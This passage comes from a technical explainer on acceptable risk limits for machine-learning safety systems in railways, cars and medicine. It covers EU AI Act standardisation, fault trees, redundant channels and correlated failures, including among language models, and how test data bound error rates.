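A camera that prevented 97% of these collisions would meet the first two limits but exceed the last by a factor of 750. Its approval would depend on whether the authority treated it as a replacement for a driver or as signalling equipment. Engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom take the second view. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) notes that the typical accuracy target for models, 80–99%, is too low to meet the tolerable hazard rates for safety integrity levels, and gives this as a reason why railways do not yet use AI where lives depend on it.

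Several limits can apply to one system, often in different units, such as deaths per year or severe accidents per year. In the method from *Risk Management Core* (2023), which deals with automated driving, engineers assign each risk to the criteria that apply to it and reduce the risk further if it violates them. In practice, the strictest applicable limit determines how far the risk must be reduced.

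### Better than human drivers overall

For automated cars, the best-known principle is *positive risk balance*, which means that the car should cause less harm than human drivers do. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) traces it to a 2017 report by the German government's ethics commission on automated driving. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise have used it as their main criterion when they talk about safety.

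*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) adds up the expected harm over every scenario in the operating domain, where exposure is how often the car meets the scenario:

R = Σ exposure × crash probability × harm per crash

Here is the calculation for two scenarios over 100 million kilometres, with invented figures.

| | Car ahead brakes | Pedestrian steps out | Total |
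|---|---|---|---|
| Times met | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | |
| Deaths per crash | 0.1 | 0.2 | |
| Crash probability, human | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 × 10⁻⁶ | |
| Crash probability, automated | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 15 × 10⁻⁶ | |
| Deaths, human | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Deaths, automated | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The automated car has a positive risk balance because it causes a third fewer deaths overall, but it kills 50% more pedestrians. All of the improvement goes to people in cars. Pedestrians have less protection and did not choose the technology. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that a road user's exposure to risk should depend on vulnerability, voluntariness and consent, a standard the car does not meet.

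A regulator could add the condition that no group may be worse off. In this example, that would keep the car off the road until its pedestrian detection improved, and there would be 0.2 more deaths for every 100 million kilometres that people drove instead. Someone who counts every life equally will find those extra deaths hard to accept. The condition is easier to defend when the maker can fix the fault quickly, and the maker knows what to fix once it knows which group is at risk.

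The result also depends on which human drivers the automated car is compared with. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions unimpaired drivers as a possible benchmark. If drunk or exhausted drivers cause 0.25 of the 0.6 deaths but drive few of the kilometres, the rate for everyone else is about 0.35, and the automated car, at 0.4, no longer passes. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* uses another strict benchmark, a "state of the art" human-driven car, which would presumably have automatic emergency braking. Many older cars on the road lack it.

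A risk target based on human performance also depends on the conditions in which that performance was measured. *Positive Trust Balance* warns against using a national fatality rate for a car that drives only in its own operating domain, and recommends counting injuries as well as deaths. In the railway data, a camera that avoided 12% of collisions in all weather would match drivers overall, but in good visibility it would do less than half as well as they do. The drivers' figure for good visibility is itself uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 40%, so a camera that avoids 25% of collisions in those conditions might be better or worse than a driver.

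Experiments can supply more data, although people behave differently in them. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements from 43 qualified train drivers, who sounded the horn in simulators when they saw a coloured cube near the track. These drivers knew that cubes would appear, while a driver in service may go months without meeting an obstacle. The cleaned data show how fast the drivers reacted, but they leave out how many cubes the drivers missed, so the failure rate can't be calculated from them.

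Averages can hide differences between groups here too. In Russian field experiments, drivers detected an adult-sized dummy at 323 metres on average and a child-sized one at 186 metres. A railway that tested its camera only with adult dummies would not learn whether the camera was worse than a driver at detecting children.

Regulators do not always excuse a specific hazard because a system is safer on average. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, acts when a vehicle breaks a standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that NHTSA has not historically considered whether the vehicle as a whole reduces net risk. A car that halves the number of deaths could therefore still face a recall for driving past stopped school buses.

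### Weighing benefit against risk

Medical treatment often carries risks that would be unacceptable if the patient did not stand to benefit. Under ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer first sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and reduces each risk to meet them. It may consider whether the medical benefits outweigh a risk only if the risk still exceeds the criteria and further reduction is not practicable, so a large benefit does not excuse leaving out a practicable safeguard.

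Suppose a program looks for lung cancer on X-rays. For every 100,000 people screened, it finds enough early cancers to save ten lives. It also sends 2,000 healthy people for a biopsy, which kills one in a thousand of them, so two people die. The program therefore saves a net eight lives. But each person screened has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ risk of dying from a false alarm, which is twice the MEM limit if people are screened yearly.

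This calculation is simple because the benefit and the harm are both measured in deaths. If the program mainly spared people anxiety, someone would have to decide how much relief justifies one death. Weighing benefit against harm is easier to justify for patients than for pedestrians, because everyone screened takes the risk in return for a chance of the benefit, and can refuse.

### What European law requires

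Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout the system's life. Their measures must bring the residual risk of each hazard, and the overall residual risk, to a level "judged to be acceptable", but the article sets no numerical limit. As adopted in 2024, the Act does not apply this article directly to trains, cars and aircraft. It leaves them to the laws for their own sectors, which are to take the Act's requirements into account.

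Amendments adopted in May 2026 postponed these duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Missing standards were one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

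CEN and CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, requires providers to set their own objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. It "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The scope of ISO 14971 is worded almost identically. The draft has separate clauses on criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. Both are necessary because small risks add up. Twenty hazards that each just meet a limit of 10⁻⁶ a year together carry a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

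The draft entered its enquiry, when national bodies comment and vote, on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists a publication date of 30 March 2027. The German comment period ended on 11 November 2026 (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). Under a temporary measure that CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced to speed up AI standards, a draft that passes its enquiry can be published without the usual formal vote. Comments then have to wait for the next version, so objections to the clauses on acceptability may not affect the first edition.

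Once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the matching parts of the Act. If the Journal lists prEN 18228 in its present form, a provider will be able to gain this presumption while choosing its own limit on acceptable risk.

### Who should choose the limit

The main argument for leaving the choice to providers is that no single limit suits both recruitment software and a machine's safety controls. The provider knows what the system is for, who will use it and what those people would use instead. Medical-device makers have long set their own limits. Fang gives an example from US public transport, where the Federal Transit Administration has each agency draw up safety goals and a risk matrix suited to its size and complexity. The draft somewhat restricts providers' choice by obliging them to consider the state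 of the art, which it defines as generally accepted good practice.

People can also apply official numbers outside their intended scope. Van Veen notes that the EU's limit of 10⁻⁹ covers only technical systems, but that it is often easy to use "10⁻⁹ per X" for other matters as well.

These reasons support having many limits, but they are weaker support for letting each provider set its own. Van Veen also observes that when organisations fill in their own risk matrices, one may rate a risk unacceptable while another only considers reducing it. A looser limit saves a provider money, which is the incentive behind the "risk hacking" that Gasiola and colleagues describe. According to Fang, people in the rail industry generally agree that a political process should set the criteria, because passengers, workers and the public all bear the risk. EU railway law shows that this is feasible, since legislators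 chose the figure of 10⁻⁹ and left the engineering to companies.

A difference in oversight also weakens the medical precedent. Before the riskier medical devices are sold, independent organisations called notified bodies review the devices and the manufacturer's reasoning about risk. Under the AI Act, most providers of Annex III systems check their own compliance.

Outsiders have had trouble finding out who writes the standard, prEN 18228. In May 2025 a complainant asked the European Commission for the affiliations of the experts on the responsible committee and the minutes of the working group in charge of it. The dispute over access reached the European Ombudsman.

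Providers could still set their own limits on acceptable risk, but they would be easier to hold to account if they had to publish those limits alongside the track record of whatever their system replaces. Without such a rule, one maker of recruitment software could wrongly reject 1% of qualified applicants and another 5%, and both could call their results acceptable, leaving applicants with no way to tell the products apart.

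## From model errors to accidents: fault trees and redundant channels

A limit such as 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour applies to a whole system, whereas tests of an ML component usually measure the share of images it gets wrong. To compare the two, engineers have to work out which other events must happen before a wrong answer hurts someone, and how often those events happen.

### A single chain of events

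Suppose a hospital group uses a model to look for lung cancer on 50,000 chest scans a year. One patient in 200 has cancer, the model misses 8% of the cancers, and one missed cancer in ten becomes untreatable before anyone finds it. With these invented figures:

harm per year = scans × prevalence × miss rate × probability that a miss causes harm
= 50,000 × 0.005 × 0.08 × 0.1 = 2 patients

Each factor has to be conditional on the ones before it. The 8% is the share of *cancers* that the model misses. The 20 cancers it misses are only 0.04% of the scans, so if it raised no false alarms, its supplier could truthfully advertise 99.96% accuracy.

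An easy mistake when adding a safeguard to the chain is to use its overall failure rate instead of its failure rate on the cases that the model missed. Suppose a radiologist also reads every scan and misses 10% of all cancers. Multiplying by 0.1 reduces the estimated harm from 2 patients a year to 0.2. But the cancers that the model missed are probably fainter than most, and the radiologist may miss 40% of those. The harm is then 0.8 patients a year, four times the first estimate.

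### Combining chains in a fault tree

Most accidents can happen in several ways, so engineers join the chains into a fault tree. At an OR gate, any one of the inputs is enough to cause the event above it. At an AND gate, all of them have to occur. For two inputs A and B:

OR: P = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)
AND: P = P(A) × P(B, given A)

For rare events, engineers usually approximate the probability of an OR gate as P(A) + P(B) and that of an AND gate as P(A) × P(B). The OR formula never underestimates the probability, even if A and B are dependent. The AND formula is correct only if A and B are independent. If B always occurs when A does, the probability of both is P(A), which can be hundreds of times as large as the product.

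*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) outlines a fault tree for an underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. The analysis starts with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team considers what would happen if each flow of data in the system came too late, had the wrong value or had no value. For example, a misclassified object can cause a wrong value in the flow from the robot's object detector to its route planner, which can lead to erratic navigation, a failed inspection or a collision with the pipeline. The team also lists safeguards, such as acoustic guidance and keeping the maximum distance when the classifier is uncertain. It then repeats the study, because a new safeguard can create new requirements.

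One entry in a HAZOP can have several causes and consequences, so it is hard to turn directly into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues therefore write each route from a cause to a consequence as a chain. The cause becomes a basic event at the bottom of the tree, the consequence becomes the top event, and the team adds the gates in between.

Engineers can calculate upwards from the basic events or downwards from a target. Suppose the robot may come too close to a pipeline or cable on one mission in 1,000. In this invented example, that can happen in three ways:

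- The navigation system loses its position (2 × 10⁻⁴ per mission).
- The thrusters fail (3 × 10⁻⁴ per mission).
- The classifier fails to recognise the object, *and* the sonar gives no warning.

The first two use up 5 × 10⁻⁴ of the target, which leaves 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the third. If the sonar fails to warn in one case out of 50, the classifier can fail on at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ / 0.02 = 0.025 of missions. With five objects to inspect per mission, that is 0.005 per object. If the classifier can't achieve this, the team can look for a cheaper solution in another component. A sonar that failed half as often would double the classifier's allowance, and thrusters that failed a third as often would raise it by 40%. Dong and colleagues recommend "what-if" calculations of this kind, followed by retraining if the classifier still falls short.

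The allowance of 0.005 is per object, but Dong and colleagues measure the probability of misclassification per image. The robot films each object many times, and one wrong image in a hundred may do no harm, so the team must define how many wrong images count as a failure before it can compare a test result with the allowance. As Dong and colleagues point out, it must also count only the mistakes that matter for safety.

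Their own fault tree has no figure for the top event. They suggest basing the target on the record of human divers and remote operators, but found too little data on either. They analyse only classification. Recognising a pipeline correctly but too late is a separate basic event, and they leave its probability to future work.

### A driverless freight train

Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) work through a full numerical calculation in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains*. GoA 4 is the highest grade of automation, with no staff on board. The hazard is again an unreported obstacle. Their limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour (SIL 3), which they justify on the grounds that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision. They consider only speeds up to 120 km/h, because they found no published failure probabilities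 for camera-based detection on faster trains.

The system has three modules, each with two channels. One channel is a neural network, and the other uses image processing without machine learning. Each channel has its own camera, processor board and power supply. A module reports an obstacle when either channel detects one, and the train brakes unless all three modules agree that the track is clear. The hazard therefore occurs only if all six channels miss the same obstacle, which makes the fault tree essentially one large AND gate. Gleirscher and colleagues also modelled faults in the sensors and the voting logic, but these hardly affected the result.

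As an example, they assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles, a rate an operator would have to establish by testing, and that the system meets an obstacle or a degraded image twice a day.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels of a module miss an obstacle | 0.04 × 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Obstacles or degraded images per hour | 2 / 24 | 0.083 |
| Hazard rate of one module, per hour | 0.083 × 0.0016 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
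| All three modules miss an obstacle | 0.0016³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazard rate of the whole system, per hour | 0.083 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Gleirscher and colleagues give an hourly rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ for a single module, less than half the rate calculated from their inputs. The error does not affect their final result, which they calculate from the probability of 0.0016 rather than the hourly rate. They later put a module's rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is consistent with the corrected figure.

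The system's rate is almost 300 times lower than the limit. On these assumptions, one channel would miss an obstacle about every 12 days, one module about every ten months, and the whole system about every 330,000 years. Nearly all of this improvement comes from multiplying the channels' miss rates. Even if each channel missed one obstacle in ten, the system's rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which still meets the limit.

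For false alarms, the same design works as an OR gate. If each channel detects a nonexistent obstacle once a month, the train will brake unnecessarily about six times a month. Gleirscher and colleagues account only for missed obstacles, but an operator would also have to include these stops, which block the line and may lead staff to switch the system off.

Voting by majority avoids part of this problem. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. In one of their examples, a car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one, so a single faulty sensor can neither cause a collision nor stop the car for nothing. Over 1,000 encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Werling and colleagues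 estimate their miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, adding a little to each count because even a sensor with no misses so far may miss one later. The vote fails if two or more sensors miss:

P = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

To get the same estimate by testing the finished car, BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure. Redundancy therefore reduces testing by a factor of 100, provided the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues assume independence only for a first analysis, reasoning that a camera, a radar and a laser scanner (lidar) work on different principles.

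### One cause for several failures

All six channels on the freight train use cameras that look at the same stretch of track, so a single cause, such as a person in dark clothes on dark ballast, can make several of them fail together. Engineers call this a common-cause failure and often describe it with a beta factor, the share of a component's failures that affect all its copies at once.

If 1% of the modules' failures have a cause that affects all three modules, the system's hazard rate is about 0.01 × 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. This is 13 times the limit and nearly 4,000 times the rate for independent modules. The other 99% of failures add little to the rate, since three separate failures almost never coincide. To meet the limit, no more than one module failure in about 1,300 may have such a cause.

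Gleirscher and colleagues do consider one common cause, bad weather. In fog the images have no discernible shapes, and in a snowstorm they look like random noise. They expect at least one channel to recognise this and trigger an emergency stop. This is plausible when the whole image is useless, but it doesn't help when the day is clear, the image is sharp and one obstacle happens to be hard to see.

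Eckhardt and Lee explained mathematically why separately developed programs fail together. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the result in a general form. Let a(x) and b(x) be the probabilities that two channels miss obstacle x. Averaged over all the obstacles that the train will meet, the probability that both miss is:

P(both miss) = average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

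The covariance is positive if obstacles that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. A finished program either misses a given obstacle or does not, so a(x) is defined over all the programs its development process might have produced.

Suppose that each channel misses 1% of ordinary obstacles and 31% of hard ones, and that one obstacle in ten is hard. Each channel's average miss rate is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.04, the rate that Gleirscher and colleagues assumed. But two channels both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.31² = 0.0097 of the obstacles, six times the product of their average rates. All six channels miss about 0.1 × 0.31⁶ = 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ of them, which gives 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ hazards per hour, or 74 times the limit. The channels in this example fail independently on any given obstacle, and they exceed the limit only because some obstacles are harder than others.

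Testing the modules separately would not reveal the problem. An assessor who correctly measured each module's miss rate as 0.0097 and multiplied the three rates would get 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and approve the train.

Littlewood and Miller extended this theory to channels developed by different methods. Ghanem reports that they showed such channels can in principle do better than independent ones, because the covariance can be negative. For example, suppose an ordinary camera misses 1% of obstacles on hot days and 7% at night, while a heat camera has the opposite rates. If half the obstacles appear in each condition, each camera misses 4% overall, but both miss the same obstacle with probability only 0.01 × 0.07 = 0.0007, less than half the 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 for independent channels.

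The freight train's design follows this idea only in part. A neural network and a conventional program will probably make some different mistakes, but both receive a poor image if there is little contrast between an obstacle and the ballast. Gleirscher and colleagues mention adding radar and lidar to reduce the hazard rate further. These sensors may help more by making the failures less alike than by adding channels.

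### Experiments with separately written programs

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before they used neural networks. In multi-version programming, separate teams write programs for the same task, and a voter compares the results. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities, without communicating, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In a million tests, the individual programs were extremely reliable, but two or more failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson concluded that any analysis of such systems has to include dependent errors.

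Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misdescribed it. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) reports that researchers working for NASA, the nuclear industry and others have since reproduced the finding, and that diversity makes a failure ten to a hundred times less likely on average.

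This range gives a rough check on the freight train. One module misses 0.0016 of the obstacles. If the second and third modules each reduce the miss rate by a factor of 10 to 100, the hazard rate lies between 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, with the limit of 10⁻⁷ in the middle. This estimate may be optimistic, because the factor of 10 to 100 comes from adding a second program, and the failures that remain after two are likely to be the hardest for a third to catch.

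In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages and obtained 48 programs that passed an entrance test of 200 cases. They then ran each program on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many pairs of programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Most of the shared failures came from one geometrical mistake, which was to draw a circle *through* three points instead of the smallest circle *containing* them.

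Ron and colleagues still recommend voting. Across all groups of three programs, majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The average overstates the benefit, because one bad program caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, and two sound programs can outvote it. Voting could not remove the geometrical mistake when two of the three programs shared it. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, about as many as most of the faulty programs did on their own.

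### Experiments with image classifiers

Neural networks could in theory fail more independently than programs, because developers can give each one different data and even train it to avoid the others' mistakes. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving*, tried both. They measured how strongly the errors of two networks are correlated, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that the networks fail on exactly the same images. If both channels have the same miss rate p and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both miss is:

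P = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

Correlation matters most for channels that rarely miss. If each channel has a miss probability of p = 0.04, a correlation of 0.04 nearly doubles the joint miss rate compared with independent channels. With p = 0.001, a correlation of only 0.001 has the same effect.

The networks classified handwritten letters and small photographs of animals and machines. Pairs of networks trained on the same data had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74. Training them on separate data reduced the correlations to 0.57–0.66, while using different architectures and starting weights made almost no difference. A statistical test rejected independence in every case.

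Gottschalk and colleagues then penalized each network during training for repeating the other's wrong answers. A strong penalty reduced the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy on letters fell from 91% to 72%. A mild penalty left the correlation at about 0.5 and made the pair slightly more accurate than before.

They also sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. With the mild penalty, the correlation on letters fell to 0.07 in the most uncertain group, the lowest value they reported for any group. It stayed close to 1 in the most confident groups. This is a problem for a safety system because it can slow the train when an answer is uncertain, but two confident answers give it no signal to do so, even if both are wrong.

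Giving the networks different views reduced correlation more than training them differently. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25 without any penalty. A heavy penalty reduced it to 0.15 but ruined several of the networks. These are small experiments on simple images, and Gottschalk and colleagues call them preliminary. Real cameras, radars and lidars differ more than two views of a digit, so their errors may be less correlated. The experiments do show that developers cannot assume errors are independent just because they used separate data or a different architecture.

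The table applies these values to the freight train, with a miss rate of 4% per channel throughout.

| Assumption | Hazards per hour | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| All six channels independent | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 290 times lower |
| Correlation of 0.07 within each module, modules independent | 6.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 15 times lower |
| Correlation of 0.6 within each module, modules independent | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12 times higher |
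| 1% of module failures affect all three modules | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times higher |
| One obstacle in ten hard for all six channels | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 74 times higher |

A correlation of 0.07 raises a module's joint miss rate from 0.0016 to 0.0043, which the design can tolerate. It could tolerate a correlation of up to about 0.23 within each module if the three modules were independent of each other. The design depends much more on independence between modules than on low correlation within them, and it is hard to see why the modules would be independent. Gleirscher and colleagues propose to train the modules differently and give them different image-processing software, but measures of this kind had limited success in the experiments.

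### Shared errors among language models

Users of language models often ask several of them the same question and take the majority answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how often pairs of models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Related models agreed most, but two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, so replacing every model in a group with a better one may make the group less diverse.

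*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of fifteen models. The vote answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. Correlated errors are probably not the only reason for the poor result, because weaker models also vote. Still, if fifteen models were independent and each answered 80% of the questions correctly, a majority would be right 99.6% of the time.

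Under the freight train's rule, one correct channel is enough, so the system fails only when every channel is wrong. In the same test, all fifteen models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each model had been wrong half the time, independently of the others, this would have happened on only 0.003%. Nobody can apply the rule directly to legal questions, because a lawyer with several different answers still has to find out which one is right, whereas a train can brake whenever any channel reports an obstacle.

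The same problem arises when one model checks another's work. Ghanem proposes measuring it with a coincident-failure ratio, which divides the observed rate of joint failures by the rate expected if the failures were independent. In the experiment with coding agents, the ratio was 429/115 = 3.7. Ghanem notes that the ratio describes a pair, not either member alone, and that this applies to people as well. A radiologist who sees the model's verdict before looking at the scan is no longer an independent reader, so a hospital that relies on two readings should have the radiologist decide first.

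### Demonstrating independence

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that someone has to verify that the channels are independent, and they propose a test. Engineers run both channels on the same images, and for each image a published algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's answer. The engineers then apply a chi-squared test, a standard check for a statistical relationship, to the two sets of pixels. If the sets are related, they retrain the network or change its structure; otherwise, they treat the channels' misses as independent and multiply the miss rates.

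This test measures the wrong quantity. Two channels that work well should both base their answers on the pixels that show the obstacle, so good channels could fail the test. Two channels could also rely on different pixels and still both miss a dark coat on dark ballast. Counting how often both channels miss the same obstacle would be more direct.

Measuring how often two channels miss the same obstacle requires a lot of data. In 1,000 images of obstacles, two independent channels that each miss 4% would both miss 1.6 images on average. With a correlation of 0.07 between their misses, they would both miss 4.3. Chance can easily hide such a difference, so a test of this size that finds no correlation is only weak evidence that the channels are independent.

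Whole modules require many more trials. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing a correlation is no higher than ρ takes roughly 4/ρ² trials at 95% confidence. A correlation of 0.0016 between two modules would double their joint miss rate. Ruling it out would take about 1.5 million encounters with obstacles, or two years of operation for a thousand trains that each meet two a day. Testing the pair directly would take about as many encounters. Redundancy therefore reduces the testing needed only if engineers accept that the modules are independent for reasons other than test results.

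Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom.

The railway standard EN 50129 is also cautious. As Gleirscher and colleagues note in their conclusion, it accepts redundancy as a way to make a design fail-safe only against random hardware faults. Redundancy works against such faults because two relays rarely wear out in the same hour, but two classifiers can fail on the same inputs from the day they enter service. The standard therefore does not accept the multiplication used to reach 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Gleirscher and colleagues propose to certify the train instead under ANSI/UL 4600, a US standard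 for autonomous products that allows for imperfect machine learning. Because that standard sets no numerical limits for integrity levels, they take their limit of 10⁻⁷ from the SIL scheme and their permission to use redundancy from another source. An approval authority could reasonably object to this combination.

### Including shared causes in the calculation

If engineers can name a shared cause, they can calculate the risk separately for each condition and then combine the results, instead of assuming independence. Werling and colleagues give the example of rain, which shortens the distance at which a car's sensors detect an obstacle and also makes the road slippery. Late detection and long braking distances therefore tend to occur together.

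Suppose it rains 10% of the time. On a dry road, the car detects an obstacle late in 1% of cases and needs an unusually long distance to brake in 1%. In rain, the figures are 10% and 50%. The overall averages are 1.9% and 5.9%, and multiplying them gives a 0.11% chance of both. Calculating separately for dry and wet roads gives 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.51%, more than four times as much.

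BMW's engineers handle many such factors in a Bayesian network, where rain is one node with arrows to both detection and braking. Werling and colleagues advise including even a weak factor if it affects several channels, because it may affect the joint failure more than it affects any one channel. The method works only for causes that someone has thought of. For the rest, an assessor can add a beta factor based on measured joint failures, or give the extra channels no credit and accept a less favourable result.

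Retraining can also invalidate the estimate. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that detects attacks on computer systems, and its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%. But the retrained network misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test cases that it had previously classified correctly. A retrained camera network may likewise begin to miss obstacles that the lidar also misses, even though its own miss rate has improved. An operator who updates one channel therefore has to measure the joint misses again.

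## Estimating an error rate from test data

The freight train's miss rate of 4% per channel was an assumption, but a tester can measure such a rate by running the model on inputs whose correct answers are known and counting the mistakes. Drawing conclusions about future inputs from this count requires several assumptions, which tests of ML components often violate.

### The error probability per input

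The *error probability per input* is the chance that a model is wrong on one input drawn from the operational profile. Dong and colleagues write it as an integral over all possible inputs x:

λ = ∫ I(x) × Op(x) dx

I(x) is 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. Op(x) is the probability of x under the operational profile. When the inputs fall into a few conditions, the integral becomes the sum of each condition's error rate multiplied by its share of the inputs. The following invented example for the railway camera covers only pictures that contain an obstacle, because thousands of easy correct answers on empty track would lower the overall error rate and make the misses hard to see.

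| Condition | Miss rate | Share of test pictures | Share of obstacles in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.1% | 90% | 60% |
| Night | 1% | 8% | 35% |
| Fog | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Overall miss rate | | 0.37% | 0.91% |

The camera misses 0.91% of obstacles in service, but a test with these pictures would give a figure of about 0.37%.

### Testing without a single error

Suppose testers draw n inputs independently from the operational profile, and the model has an error probability of p. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the number of tests:

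(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

If a model passes n tests without an error, 3/n is an approximate 95% upper confidence bound on its error probability. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model with a higher error probability would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The bound comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, using the fact that ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

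| Target | Testing needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 10⁻² per input | 299 inputs |
| 10⁻³ per input | 2,995 inputs |
| 10⁻⁴ per input | 29,956 inputs |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours (3,400 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (340,000 years) |

If one error occurs, the tester needs about 4.7/p inputs instead of 3/p, and two errors raise the number to 6.3/p. A model that only just meets a target error probability of 10⁻³ has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests without an error, while a model with a tenth of that error probability has a 74% chance. Developers therefore have to build a model much better than the target or plan a longer test that allows for some errors.

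In theory, developers could bound the error probability from the training data, without a separate test set. Delseny and colleagues work through one such bound from statistical learning theory. The gap between the error rate in training and the error rate in use is at most about √(VC/N), where N is the number of training examples and VC measures the model's complexity. For a deep network with a complexity of 10⁵, reducing the gap to 10⁻⁵ takes about 10¹⁵ examples. A separate test set would need 300,000 inputs without an error to support the same figure. The learning bound requires far more data because it has to hold for every model that training could have produced, whereas a test concerns one finished model.

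### The limits for very reliable systems

In 1993 two papers showed how far testing falls short of the targets for aircraft. NASA's Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, started by converting errors per input into failures over time. If a program receives K inputs per hour, the probability that it fails within t hours is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷᵗ ≈ 1 − e⁻ᴷᵖᵗ

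A flight-control program may read its inputs ten times a second. For the program to have a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, its error rate can be no more than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and the first failure among 10,000 copies running in parallel would still take an average of 114 years.

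Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could demonstrate the required failure rate sooner by removing each bug as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs. Just finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach that rate would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different method. If a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and the tester knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. The tester would have to see it run for 10⁹ hours without failing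 to give it an even chance of lasting another 10⁹ hours.

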